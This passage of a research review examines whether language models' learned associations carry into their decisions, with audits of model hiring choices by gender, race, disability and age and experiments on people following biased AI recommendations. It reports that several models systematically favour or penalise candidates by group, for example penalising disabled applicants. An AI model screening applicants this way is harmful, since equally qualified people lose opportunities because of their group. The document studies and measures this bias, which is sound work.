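The pattern disappeared only when they removed both sources. A pretrained model hardly needs the task data to acquire the bias, and a model without pretraining can learn much of it from task data with even a few mentions of a word like "gay". Repairing only one source therefore achieves little. A developer who removes every mention of gay people from the task data can still end up with a classifier that treats "gay" as an insult, so the failed repairs don't show that pretraining is harmless.

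The results come from one small English model and two classification tasks. In both tasks the fine-tuning data was itself strongly biased, so the pretrained model's bias had less chance to affect the decisions.

### Prompting without changing the weights

A prompt supplies at most a few examples, so the model has to rely on what it already learned. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias transfers more strongly when a model is prompted. They used four instruction-tuned next-word models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B.

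The sentences came from WinoBias, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. For the intrinsic measure, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the two occupations. They then asked the same model a multiple-choice question about the same sentence, with no worked examples (zero-shot) or with three (few-shot). In every setting, the score for each of 40 occupations is the difference between how often the model chooses that occupation when the pronoun is "he" and when it is "she". A model that chooses "carpenter" in 70% of the sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she" scores 40 points for carpenters. Aggregate bias is the average absolute value of these scores.

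| | Aggregate bias, intrinsic | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Correlation with intrinsic scores (zero-shot, few-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 | 0.98, 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | – | 29.2 | 0.98, 0.98 |

(The table leaves out Mistral's zero-shot bias because the published figures for that setting are identical to Llama 8B's in every column, which is probably a copying error.)

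The correlation across occupations was at least 0.94 in every model. It stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers gave Llama 8B between 20 and 100 examples, even when all of them contradicted the stereotypes. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't weaken the correlation either, and aggregate bias was higher with this prompt (34.4) than with a plain question (27.8).

These correlations are less remarkable than they look, because WinoBias has 20 occupations dominated by men and 20 dominated by women. Any two measures that clearly separate the two groups will correlate strongly, even if they rank the occupations within each group quite differently.

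All four models had been through instruction tuning, so the main results don't show that the pattern came from pretraining. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore compared Mistral and Falcon with their versions before instruction tuning. The intrinsic scores correlated at 0.99 and 0.98, and prompting the earlier versions directly gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The pattern was present before instruction tuning in at least these two models.

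In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied bias in arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, rather than bias about social groups. They tested whether a model's favourite answer stayed the same when they put the question in 30 everyday scenarios. In OLMo 3, the share of questions with a stable favourite rose from 9.8% after pretraining to 12.6% by the end of post-training, while the share with a favourite that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. If social biases behave similarly, a bias found with a single prompt may depend on that prompt's wording, while one that survives rewording probably comes from pretraining.

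For groups other than men and women, Sivakumar and colleagues tested only Llama 8B, using BBQ questions whose text gives the answer. The lowest correlations between intrinsic and prompted bias were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The correlation for age is weak evidence because it comes from only two groups, old and not old, over five runs. With two groups, the correlation will be close to 1 whenever the bias keeps its direction and varies little between runs. The lower correlation for nationality may partly reflect the larger number of groups, as well as weaker transfer.

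### A smaller bias with the same pattern

A correlation measures whether bias follows the same pattern across occupations, not how large the bias is. If a model's scores for carpenters, cooks and nurses are 60, 20 and −60 before prompting and 6, 2 and −6 afterwards, the correlation is exactly 1 even though the bias has fallen by 90%.

Zero-shot prompting cut Llama 70B's aggregate bias from 22.0 to 9.9 points, but the pattern across occupations persisted at 0.94. An employer would care that the model made biased choices less often, and also that the remaining ones mostly went against the same people.

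The average can also hide where the improvement happened. In Llama 8B, zero-shot prompting reduced bias from 27.7 to 7.3 points in sentences whose grammar or meaning determines who the pronoun refers to, but bias rose slightly in ambiguous sentences, from 46.0 to 48.7. The multiple-choice format seems to have helped the model find the right answer when there was one, without making it less likely to use a stereotype in ambiguous sentences.

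The distinction between pattern and size also matters for judging remedies. Sivakumar and colleagues tried several prompts meant to reduce bias and concluded that none consistently prevented transfer across models, tasks and groups. The table compares three of these prompts with zero-shot prompting in the two Llama models.

| | Llama 8B: aggregate bias | Llama 8B: correlation | Llama 70B: aggregate bias | Llama 70B: correlation |
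|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 0.98 | 9.9 | 0.94 |
| Asking the model to reconsider its answer | 29.6 | 0.97 | 10.6 | 0.95 |
| Neutral placeholders, then the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| Asserting the opposite stereotype | 18.1 | −0.62 | 29.0 | −0.80 |

The prompt in the last row makes claims of the form "all nurses are men". It reversed the correlation in both models and nearly tripled Llama 70B's bias by replacing one stereotype with its opposite. The reversal might look like success if the aim were only to stop transfer.

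The placeholder method first asks the question with neutral terms in place of the original ones, then asks it again with the originals. It looks better when judged by the size of the bias than by the correlation. Aggregate bias fell in Falcon too, from 28.2 to 18.0, although the correlation stayed at 0.93 and accuracy dropped from 93% to 77%. For age, religion and the other BBQ categories, the results include correlations and accuracy but not the size of the bias, so it is unclear whether the method made decisions fairer for those groups.

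### Why the correlations disagree

Researchers disagreed about whether intrinsic measures predict extrinsic bias before these experiments. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) studied older models that give each word the same vector in every context. Their intrinsic measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), checks for associations between groups of words, for example whether male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words. They repeatedly made the vectors more or less biased, trained a system on each version to resolve pronouns or detect hate speech, and measured its errors. Across hundreds of systems in English and Spanish, they found no reliable correlation between WEAT scores and bias in those errors. The correlation was moderately high in a few conditions, but absent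 or negative in most.

Part of the problem was that the two measures covered different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the task data. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even with the new lists, a WEAT score showing no bias did not mean the system was fair. At that score, the pronoun system's performance still differed by about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

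The choice of test sentences can also create or remove a correlation in newer models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. The same measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in extrinsic bias when calculated on WinoBias. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that intrinsic measures often disagree with each other, depending on the sentence templates and vectors they use, and did not correlate with unfair allocation in later tasks.

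*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 models, including BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Models with larger differences between groups on StereoSet did not show larger differences in how stereotyped their generated text was (the correlation was −0.32 for gender and −0.18 for race, neither statistically significant). Better-matched measures agreed more closely in some cases. When the researchers rebuilt one intrinsic measure around toxic words instead of unpleasant ones, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender. But restricting the race comparison to groups that appeared in both tests raised the StereoSet correlation for race only from −0.18 to 0.08.

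Sivakumar and colleagues avoided mismatched measures by using the same score on the same sentences. This makes their comparison cleaner and helps explain why their correlations are so high. They show that a model's associations predict its answers about those sentences, which is narrower than showing that they predict its behaviour on a different task.

Sivakumar and colleagues used their correlations to test whether, within one model, bias falls on the same occupations in both settings, whereas Cao and colleagues tested whether a model with less intrinsic bias behaves less unequally than other models. The two tests can give different answers. Llama 8B had more intrinsic bias than Falcon (36.9 against 29.5) but slightly less with few-shot prompting (25.7 against 27.1), even though each model kept nearly the same pattern across occupations. So a company that chooses the model with less intrinsic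 bias may not get the fairer system.

How developers adapt the model probably matters too. Fine-tuning for classification adds a new output layer and adjusts the model on thousands of labelled examples, which can overwrite or duplicate what it learned before. Prompting does not change the weights. This difference is the most natural explanation for why Steed's classifiers hardly changed when the pretrained model did, while Sivakumar's models carried their patterns over.

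However, prompting doesn't guarantee a strong correlation, since Cao and colleagues found weak ones even when a model simply continued a prompt. The type of model might also contribute, because RoBERTa guesses hidden words and is 560 times smaller than Llama 70B. None of these studies fine-tuned and prompted the same model and scored both versions in the same way, so we can't separate the effects of size, training objective and adaptation.

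### From correlation to cause

Steed's and Sivakumar's correlations can't establish that intrinsic bias causes biased decisions, because the same training text could cause both. Sivakumar and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim. A stronger test is to reduce the intrinsic bias and see whether the decisions change. Steed and colleagues did this and found little effect, but they cite Jin and colleagues (2021), who found that an extra stage of fine-tuning to reduce bias did help in later tasks.

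Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on three newer next-word models in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They trained each model to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. They then fine-tuned it to make predictions about people from census or credit records. The table compares the gap in probability between the two answers with the gap in the model's error rates for men and women when it predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 or is employed.

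| | Intrinsic gap | Error-rate gap, income | Error-rate gap, employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.275 → 0.265 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.258 → 0.244 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.318 → 0.288 |

In these two tasks, every error-rate gap shrank and accuracy hardly changed. With a third dataset and two other measures of fairness included, 23 of 27 comparisons improved. This is evidence that reducing a pretrained model's bias also reduces bias after fine-tuning, but the effect is small. Removing 85% to 93% of the intrinsic gap removed only 4% to 11% of the error-rate gap in the first two tasks. On the third dataset, a small set of German credit records, the error-rate gap halved for Phi-3 and nearly doubled for Llama.

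This experiment should favour transfer more than Steed's did, because its records stated each person's sex, while Steed's biographies had no pronouns. A model can use an association with "male" more easily when the word appears in its input. Arzaghi and colleagues also compared the treated models with untreated ones, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training and not from the reduced bias.

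A strong association can also have almost no effect on a decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames that suggest an elite or an ordinary background. In one set of prompts, the models had to divide 100 points between outcomes of different status, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. In another, they had to score invented candidates for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid who had the same qualifications but different surnames.

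In the association test, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored elite surnames 62 points higher than common ones for high status, but its decision scores for otherwise identical candidates differed by only 0.01 points. The same gaps for Claude Sonnet 5 were 54 points and 0.05 points. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was small enough to meet a limit set in advance, a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. The other three results were too uncertain or too close to that limit.

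Models with stronger associations did not reliably show larger effects on decisions (a correlation of 0.20). But with only eight models, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The candidates' profiles also contained four kinds of relevant evidence, which left little to guess. The experiment doesn't cover decisions made with little evidence, as in the ambiguous sentences where Llama 8B's bias remained largest.

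## What current models do with gender, race, age and disability in hiring

Employers already use language models to screen job applications. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites the case as a reason to test the models themselves. Many recent tests find a small advantage for women and Black candidates, but others find the opposite, sometimes for the same model.

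### The correspondence experiment

Most of these audits borrow the correspondence experiment from labour economics. Researchers send employers applications that differ only in a detail that signals a group, usually the name, and compare how many replies each group gets. In a Boston and Chicago experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that applicants with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

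An audit of a model works the same way, except that the model reads the applications. The two applications form a counterfactual pair, so the method doesn't test whether error rates are equal across groups. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, point out that a program that deleted every name before rating candidates would pass a name-based test, even if other parts of the CV still put one group at a disadvantage.

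### Small effects that grow in post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public labour data, each with a CV. They made eight versions of every CV, one for each combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not disabled, and stated these attributes in a block of personal details. A model read the job requirements and two CVs, then chose a candidate by answering "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 of these choices.

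The two CVs came from different candidates, so they differed in qualifications as well as in group. Wang and colleagues separated the two influences with a regression:

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = Σ β_d Δd + δ · ΔX + λ Δp

Here Δd is the difference between candidates i and j on an attribute d, such as gender, ΔX is the difference in their qualifications, and Δp is the difference in their position in the prompt. The coefficient β_d is the effect of the attribute when everything else is equal. For women it was 0.119 across the 20 post-trained models, which multiplies the odds of being chosen by e^0.119, or 1.13. Between a man and a woman with the same qualifications, the models would choose the woman about 53 times in 100.

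The coefficient was 0.079 for Black candidates (52 times in 100) and −0.066 for disabled candidates (48 times in 100). Being a woman helped a candidate roughly as much as an extra year of education, and being Black helped roughly as much as an extra eight months. Being disabled hurt a candidate roughly as much as having six months less education. Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Some models favoured disabled candidates and others penalised them, with a penalty on average.

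Ten of the post-trained models had a pretrained version that Wang and colleagues could test in the same way. The table gives a candidate's chance of being chosen over an equally qualified candidate from the other group, calculated from the study's coefficients. The last column divides each effect by the effect of one more year of education.

| | Chance of being chosen: pretrained → post-trained | Growth of the effect | Worth in years of education: pretrained → post-trained |
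|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6% → 53.2% | 396% | 1.2 → 1.3 |
| Black candidates | 50.5% → 52.4% | 413% | 0.9 → 1.0 |
| Disabled candidates | 49.1% → 47.8% | 152% | −1.6 → −0.9 |

The growth figures look large because the pretrained effects were close to zero. An increase of 396% made the advantage about five times as large, but this changed a woman's chance by less than three percentage points.

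The pretrained models chose almost at random and barely responded to qualifications. Post-training made them respond several times more strongly to education, experience, grades and skills, as well as to group. Relative to those qualifications (last column), the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only modestly and the penalty for disability shrank. Post-training still increased the absolute penalty for disability, but much of that increase may have come from making the models' choices less random rather than from teaching them a new prejudice.

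Missing information made the disability penalty worse. For candidates with no work experience, the CV also omitted the skills a job would have shown. In the post-trained models, the disability coefficient was −0.07 for candidates with experience and −0.12 for those without. Women without experience still had an advantage, but a smaller one. The disability penalty was also larger in occupations that employ more disabled people, and the advantage for women grew with the wage.

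A meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments, which Wang and colleagues compare with the models, found that employers gave women 4% more positive responses than men, Black applicants 32% fewer than White applicants, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than others. The models instead favor Black applicants over White applicants, favor women more strongly than employers do, and penalize disabled applicants by only 6%. The racial contrast is smaller against the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which implies a gap of only about 9% among employers. Employers in these studies also weren't forced to choose between two people whose race, gender and disability were stated explicitly.

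### Why disability might be different

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data of OLMo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. Its instruction-tuning set has about 2.15 million examples, including 110,295 about safety, which they classified by topic using another model. Disability came up in 4.6% of the safety examples, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider among examples that argue for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

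They also examined the model's internal vectors by changing one candidate's label, for example from "not disabled" to "disabled", and measuring how far the change pushed the model toward choosing that person. By the final layer of the larger OLMo 3 model, post-training had raised this effect by 0.44 for race and 0.27 for gender, but lowered it by 0.08 for disability.

This account is plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not test it by training a model on more examples about disability. Three groups in one family of models are too few to show that the number of examples determines the effect. A shortage of supportive examples would also explain a smaller advantage more naturally than it would explain a penalty. Wang and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that norms about race and gender mostly demand identical treatment, whereas disabled workers may need adjustments that employers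 may see as a cost.

### Audits that found other directions

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, describe an experiment with embedding models, which turn text into vectors instead of writing answers. They put different names on 554 CVs, measured how closely each CV's vector matched a job description's, and shortlisted the closest 10%. Across three models and nine occupations, they ran 27 tests of whether one group was overrepresented on the shortlist.

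Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% of the tests and women's in 11.1%. White names had it in 85.1% and Black names in 8.6%. Black men fared worst, losing to White men in every test. These are percentages of tests, not an applicant's chances of being shortlisted. The choice of names may have contributed to the racial gap. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black men's names, which makes it hard to separate a preference for White names from a preference for common ones.

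*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested six open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website, without CVs. The models recommended either "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", whom the prompt described as equally qualified. The share of recommendations that went to women ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma 2, and was 41.0% for Llama 3.1.

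Gao and colleagues tested a task closer to a real screening decision, using 6,007 real US job advertisements and pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name. They gave each of 14 models one candidate at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The yes rate for GPT-3.5, from 2023, was 2.12 percentage points higher for White names than for Black names, and 1.92 points higher for men than for women. No later model significantly favoured White or male candidates. The largest gaps in the other direction were 3.01 points in favour of Black names, in Llama 3.1 8B, and 5.80 points in favour of women, in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable race or gender gap.

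Even the larger gaps affect only a minority of applications. GPT-3.5 gave the Black and White versions of a candidate different answers in 5.8% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 15%.

### Model generation, format and wording

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training after 2023. That fits the results of Wang and colleagues, but their audit includes only one older model. GPT-3.5 has also shown the opposite preference. Gaebler and colleagues asked it and seven other models to rate real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, including CVs and interview transcripts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher, and GPT-3.5 was about average. The result held when they moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may account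 for part of the difference, but the task probably matters too.

The influence of the task is clearer in Llama 3.1 8B. It favoured men when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave it only an advertisement and two titles, but women when Wang and colleagues gave it two full CVs. In the first study, the model had no evidence about the candidates, so it could rely only on its associations between the job and each gender.

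Comparing candidates also tends to produce larger gaps than rating them one at a time. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between a man's CV and a woman's for 70 professions, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases. When they rated the same CVs separately from 1 to 10, women scored only negligibly higher. A difference that small can still decide a direct comparison. If a model rates one CV 8.01 and another 8.00, an employer who interviews everyone rated above 7 will interview both candidates, but an employer who asks the model for the better one will always get the candidate rated 8.01.

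A forced choice between two candidates can therefore exaggerate a tiny preference, and *Beyond the Name* (2026) raises the broader question of whether pairwise audits measure discrimination or an effect of the answers they allow. The pairwise result is still relevant to employers, because they rank candidates for scarce places. Judging candidates one at a time doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, since Gao and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues found gaps with that method.

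In Rozado's experiment, most models also favoured the candidate listed first. A company that always lists applicants in the same order could create a larger inequality than the one it is trying to detect. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which gender got which label, the gender difference disappeared.

The preference for women also depends on whether the outcome is desirable. In a second set of experiments, Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose which of two people would receive a desirable outcome, such as a promotion or a loan, or an undesirable one, such as a layoff or an eviction. Women received 56.4% of the desirable outcomes, or 54.1% when only their names indicated their gender, and 48.7% of the undesirable ones. An audit of layoffs alone would therefore almost entirely miss the preference for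 women that the same models show in promotions.

Instructions about the recruiter's personality can have a much larger effect. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama 3.1 to adopt different personalities. It recommended women for 11% of jobs when told to be disagreeable, and for more than 95% when told to be very open to experience. The disagreeable version also more often refused to choose, citing discrimination.

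The wording of a job advertisement can change which candidates a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates over White ones, while language about cultural fit put non-White candidates at a disadvantage. Gender preferences depended on whether the advertisement used assertive or caring vocabulary. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) also added culture-fit language, along with weaker candidates and looser prompts, but race and gender effects remained very small in the three models it tested. The audit first confirmed that the models could distinguish strong candidates from weak ones, because a model that ignored the CVs would also look fair.

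### More women hired, the same stereotypes

The advantage for women is compatible with the evidence from Sivakumar and colleagues that instruction tuning leaves occupational pronoun bias largely in place, because a model can favour women in every job and still favour them more for nursing than for carpentry. The same explanation applies to the stories that Gadhia and colleagues analysed.

Wang and colleagues' coefficients give rough estimates of a woman's chance of being chosen over an equally qualified man, at average wages and employment. In the pretrained models, this chance rose from 49.9% in the occupation with the lowest share of women to 51.3% in the one with the highest. After post-training, the corresponding figures were 52.7% and 53.6%. Post-training seems to have raised women's chances by a similar amount across occupations. There was no statistically significant change in how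 much their chances rose with the share of women in an occupation, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that this relationship disappeared.

Of the six models Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested, Gemma 2 recommended women most often. It also separated men and women by occupation the most after they adjusted each model's threshold so that half of its recommendations went to women. Gemma scored 38% on an index where 0% means men and women are distributed identically across occupations and 100% means complete separation. Even after this adjustment, most models also recommended women for lower-paid jobs. An audit that reports only the total number of women selected would miss both problems.

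Pronoun tests and hiring audits also involve different tasks. A pronoun test leaves a person's gender unspecified, and the model infers it from the occupation. A hiring audit states or signals each candidate's gender, and the model judges who is better. Post-training can change how a model compares a man with a woman without changing which gender it associates with the word "nurse".

### Age and the problem of experience

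Age is harder to test than race or gender because an older applicant normally has a longer work history. If a researcher adds 20 years to both age and experience, a higher score may reflect the experience. If the experience stays the same, the older applicant has an unexplained gap or a late start.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women appeared younger than men across occupations in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. Across 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", the more strongly GPT-2 Large associated a category with men, the more it associated that category with older people (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other language models gave similar results.

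The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 CVs for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. On average, the women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. A chatbot asked to draft a CV from little more than a name and a job title could therefore produce a weaker one if the name is a woman's.

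When the model scored these CVs from 1 to 100, older applicants scored higher, and each year of age added about 0.04 points more for men than for women, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Young women scored higher than young men, but older men received the highest scores.

These scores are weak evidence that the model discriminates by age. The researchers list occupation and the applicant's name as controls in the regression, but not experience. The same model had written longer careers for some applicants than for others, and may have scored those applicants higher because of their experience. The larger gain for men could have the same cause if the CVs of older men described more experience than those of older women.

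*Minimal But Conditional* supports this reading. The only systematic preference it found was for candidates who appeared more experienced, and most of that preference came from how the researchers had built the CVs. A modest effect remained when the prompt was casual. Neither study found that models penalise older applicants in general, but neither rules out a penalty for an older person with the same experience as a younger one.

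### Bias or correction?

People disagree about whether to call it a bias when a model gives a small advantage to a group that employers have long treated unfairly. The dispute is partly between individual fairness, which requires the same decision for both members of a counterfactual pair, and group fairness, which compares outcomes across groups and may permit different treatment to make those outcomes more equal. Rozado notes that the two can be incompatible, so a system has to prioritize one.

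Gao and colleagues take the individual view, regarding the older preference for White candidates and its reversal as equally undesirable because a screening tool that systematically favours any group fails to treat applicants equally. An article on Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's website, also warns against treating the advantage for women and minorities as a fix, since it may be an overcorrection from post-training. The applicant who loses the job is also harmed, whether or not that person ever benefited from discrimination.

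One argument for models favoring Black candidates is that this corrects for human discrimination. If other employers give Black applicants fewer chances, a Black candidate may have had to overcome more to reach the same qualifications, so an identical CV may understate that person's ability. A small advantage from one screening tool could also offset some of the disadvantage elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that models gave women and Black candidates more credit than others for the same skills and experience, which is compatible with such an inference, but they leave open whether the inference is accurate.

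The advantages that models give some groups do not fit well with a deliberate correction for past discrimination. In the experiments with human employers, disabled applicants faced the largest penalty and women had a slight advantage, yet the models helped women most and did not help disabled candidates. Callbacks measure only part of women's disadvantage, which also includes pay and promotion. But a correction should still have a stated purpose and a defensible size, and the advantages models give change with the model, the prompt and the number of CVs on the page. An employer who wants to correct for past discrimination would do better to adopt an explicit, lawful policy than to rely on a model's preferences.

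Human discrimination varies between employers, so an applicant whom one firm rejects unfairly may do better at another. But Wang and colleagues found the same broad pattern in every model family they tested, so if many firms adopt such models, the same applicants could lose out repeatedly.

### Whether people follow biased recommendations

Many companies have a person review the model's recommendations, which can reduce bias if reviewers notice and correct it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether they do, using 528 participants in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all men with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants who rejected the fifth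 candidate therefore had to choose either two White candidates and one non-White candidate or the reverse.

The researchers controlled the bias of the simulated AI that made the recommendations. They based its moderate bias toward White candidates on embedding models like those in Wilson and Caliskan's audit, and reversed it for comparison. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose two White candidates.

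| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Favouring White candidates about three quarters of the time | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Favouring non-White candidates about three quarters of the time | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Only White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI was moderately biased in either direction, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. They resisted somewhat only when the AI recommended one race exclusively, and even then they followed it about 85% to 90% of the time.

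The four qualified candidates were about equally good, which made it easy to follow the AI's recommendation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would accept a biased recommendation when another candidate was clearly better. The participants were recruited online and were mostly not hiring specialists, although previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. On average, the moderate bias was far stronger than the 53-to-47 preferences that Wang and colleagues found, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people respond to a bias that small. Still, a model's preference for a group is most likely to decide the outcome when candidates are closely matched, and the reviewers did little to counter it in that situation.

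Distrusting the AI didn't reliably stop participants from being influenced by it. Among those who called its recommendations poor, participants who saw only non-White candidates recommended for high-status jobs were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than without AI. Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before rather than after reading the CVs. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Preference for Black candidates in high-status jobs was 13% higher among those who took it first, but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant.

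## Finding and masking the words that reveal a group

A model has to detect someone's group in the text to use it in a decision, so developers can try to hide the words that reveal it. The simplest method deletes every word on a fixed list of identity words. Other methods look for additional words that reveal the group by counting which words occur together or by measuring how much each word affects a prediction.

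### Deleting a fixed list of words

The simplest method is called scrubbing. De-Arteaga and colleagues scrubbed the biographies in Bias in Bios by deleting each person's first name and 11 other words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They compare this to the curtain that hides musicians at orchestra auditions. The remaining words may still reveal a person's gender, just as a jury can still hear a musician's shoes through a curtain.

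Scrubbing narrowed the TPR gaps and left accuracy about the same, but some gaps remained very large. Women's advantage in TPR also still tended to be greater in occupations with a higher share of women. Across three types of classifier, this correlation fell only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74. Gaps with this pattern exaggerate an occupation's gender imbalance. For example, before scrubbing, the simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it recognised.

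De-Arteaga and colleagues then trained new classifiers to guess each person's gender from the scrubbed text. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time and knowing the occupation wouldn't help. The classifiers were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time. The most revealing words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", and the occupation classifier gave these proxy words more weight when the pronouns were missing. So many other words correlated somewhat with gender that the researchers thought it unfeasible to delete them all.

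Scrubbing only the training text can also backfire. One classifier had never seen "she" in training, yet it gave the word much more weight than usual when it appeared in a test biography. The classifier had started from ready-made word vectors, which already contained information about "she". Developers therefore also need to scrub the text that the finished system reads.

### Finding proxy words by counting

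Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, developed D-BIAS, a method that masks proxy words along with identity words. Steed and colleagues had found that scrubbing the task data does little to reduce bias in pretrained models, and Panda and colleagues suspected that proxies were the reason. During pretraining, BERT often has to predict a hidden identity word from its neighbours, or a neighbour from the identity word. These neighbours can then act as proxies for the identity word during fine-tuning.

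The first step is to count how often each word w in the task data occurs with each identity word a, and to calculate their normalised pointwise mutual information:

nPMI(w, a) = log [p(w, a) / (p(w) p(a))] / −log p(w, a)

Here p(w) and p(a) are the shares of texts that contain each word, and p(w, a) is the share that contain both. The score is 1 if the words always occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance, and −1 if they never do.

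Suppose that in 1,000 texts, "Muslim" occurs in 50, "mosque" occurs in 20, and both words occur together in 10. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together in about one text (50 × 20 / 1,000). The actual number is ten times as high, so the score is log 10 / −log 0.01 = 0.5.

Next, D-BIAS takes each word's highest score across all identity words and masks the word everywhere if that score reaches a threshold, θ. In the biographies, the male pronouns count together as one identity word and the female pronouns as another. Panda and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, so they didn't tune the method for fairness. They exempted punctuation and very common words such as "the" from masking.

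Finally, they replace the selected words with BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, and fine-tune BERT on the result.

The score is unreliable for rare words. In the example above, a word that occurs in only one text scores 0.43 if that text happens to contain "Muslim", almost as high as the score for "mosque". Panda and colleagues acknowledge that rare pairings can dominate. In their Wikipedia comments, the top words for "Muslim" include "islam" and "ummah", but also the misspelling "tolerent" and the string "divorce-divorce-divorce".

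### How much proxy masking adds

Panda and colleagues compared D-BIAS with scrubbing and with masking 30% of words at random. The table shows their results on the biographies. The TPR gap measure is the square root of the average squared gap across the 28 occupations.

| | TPR gap measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.145 | 86.0% |
| Random masking | 0.110 | 85.4% |
| Scrubbing | 0.103 | 85.9% |
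| D-BIAS | 0.088 | 84.4% |

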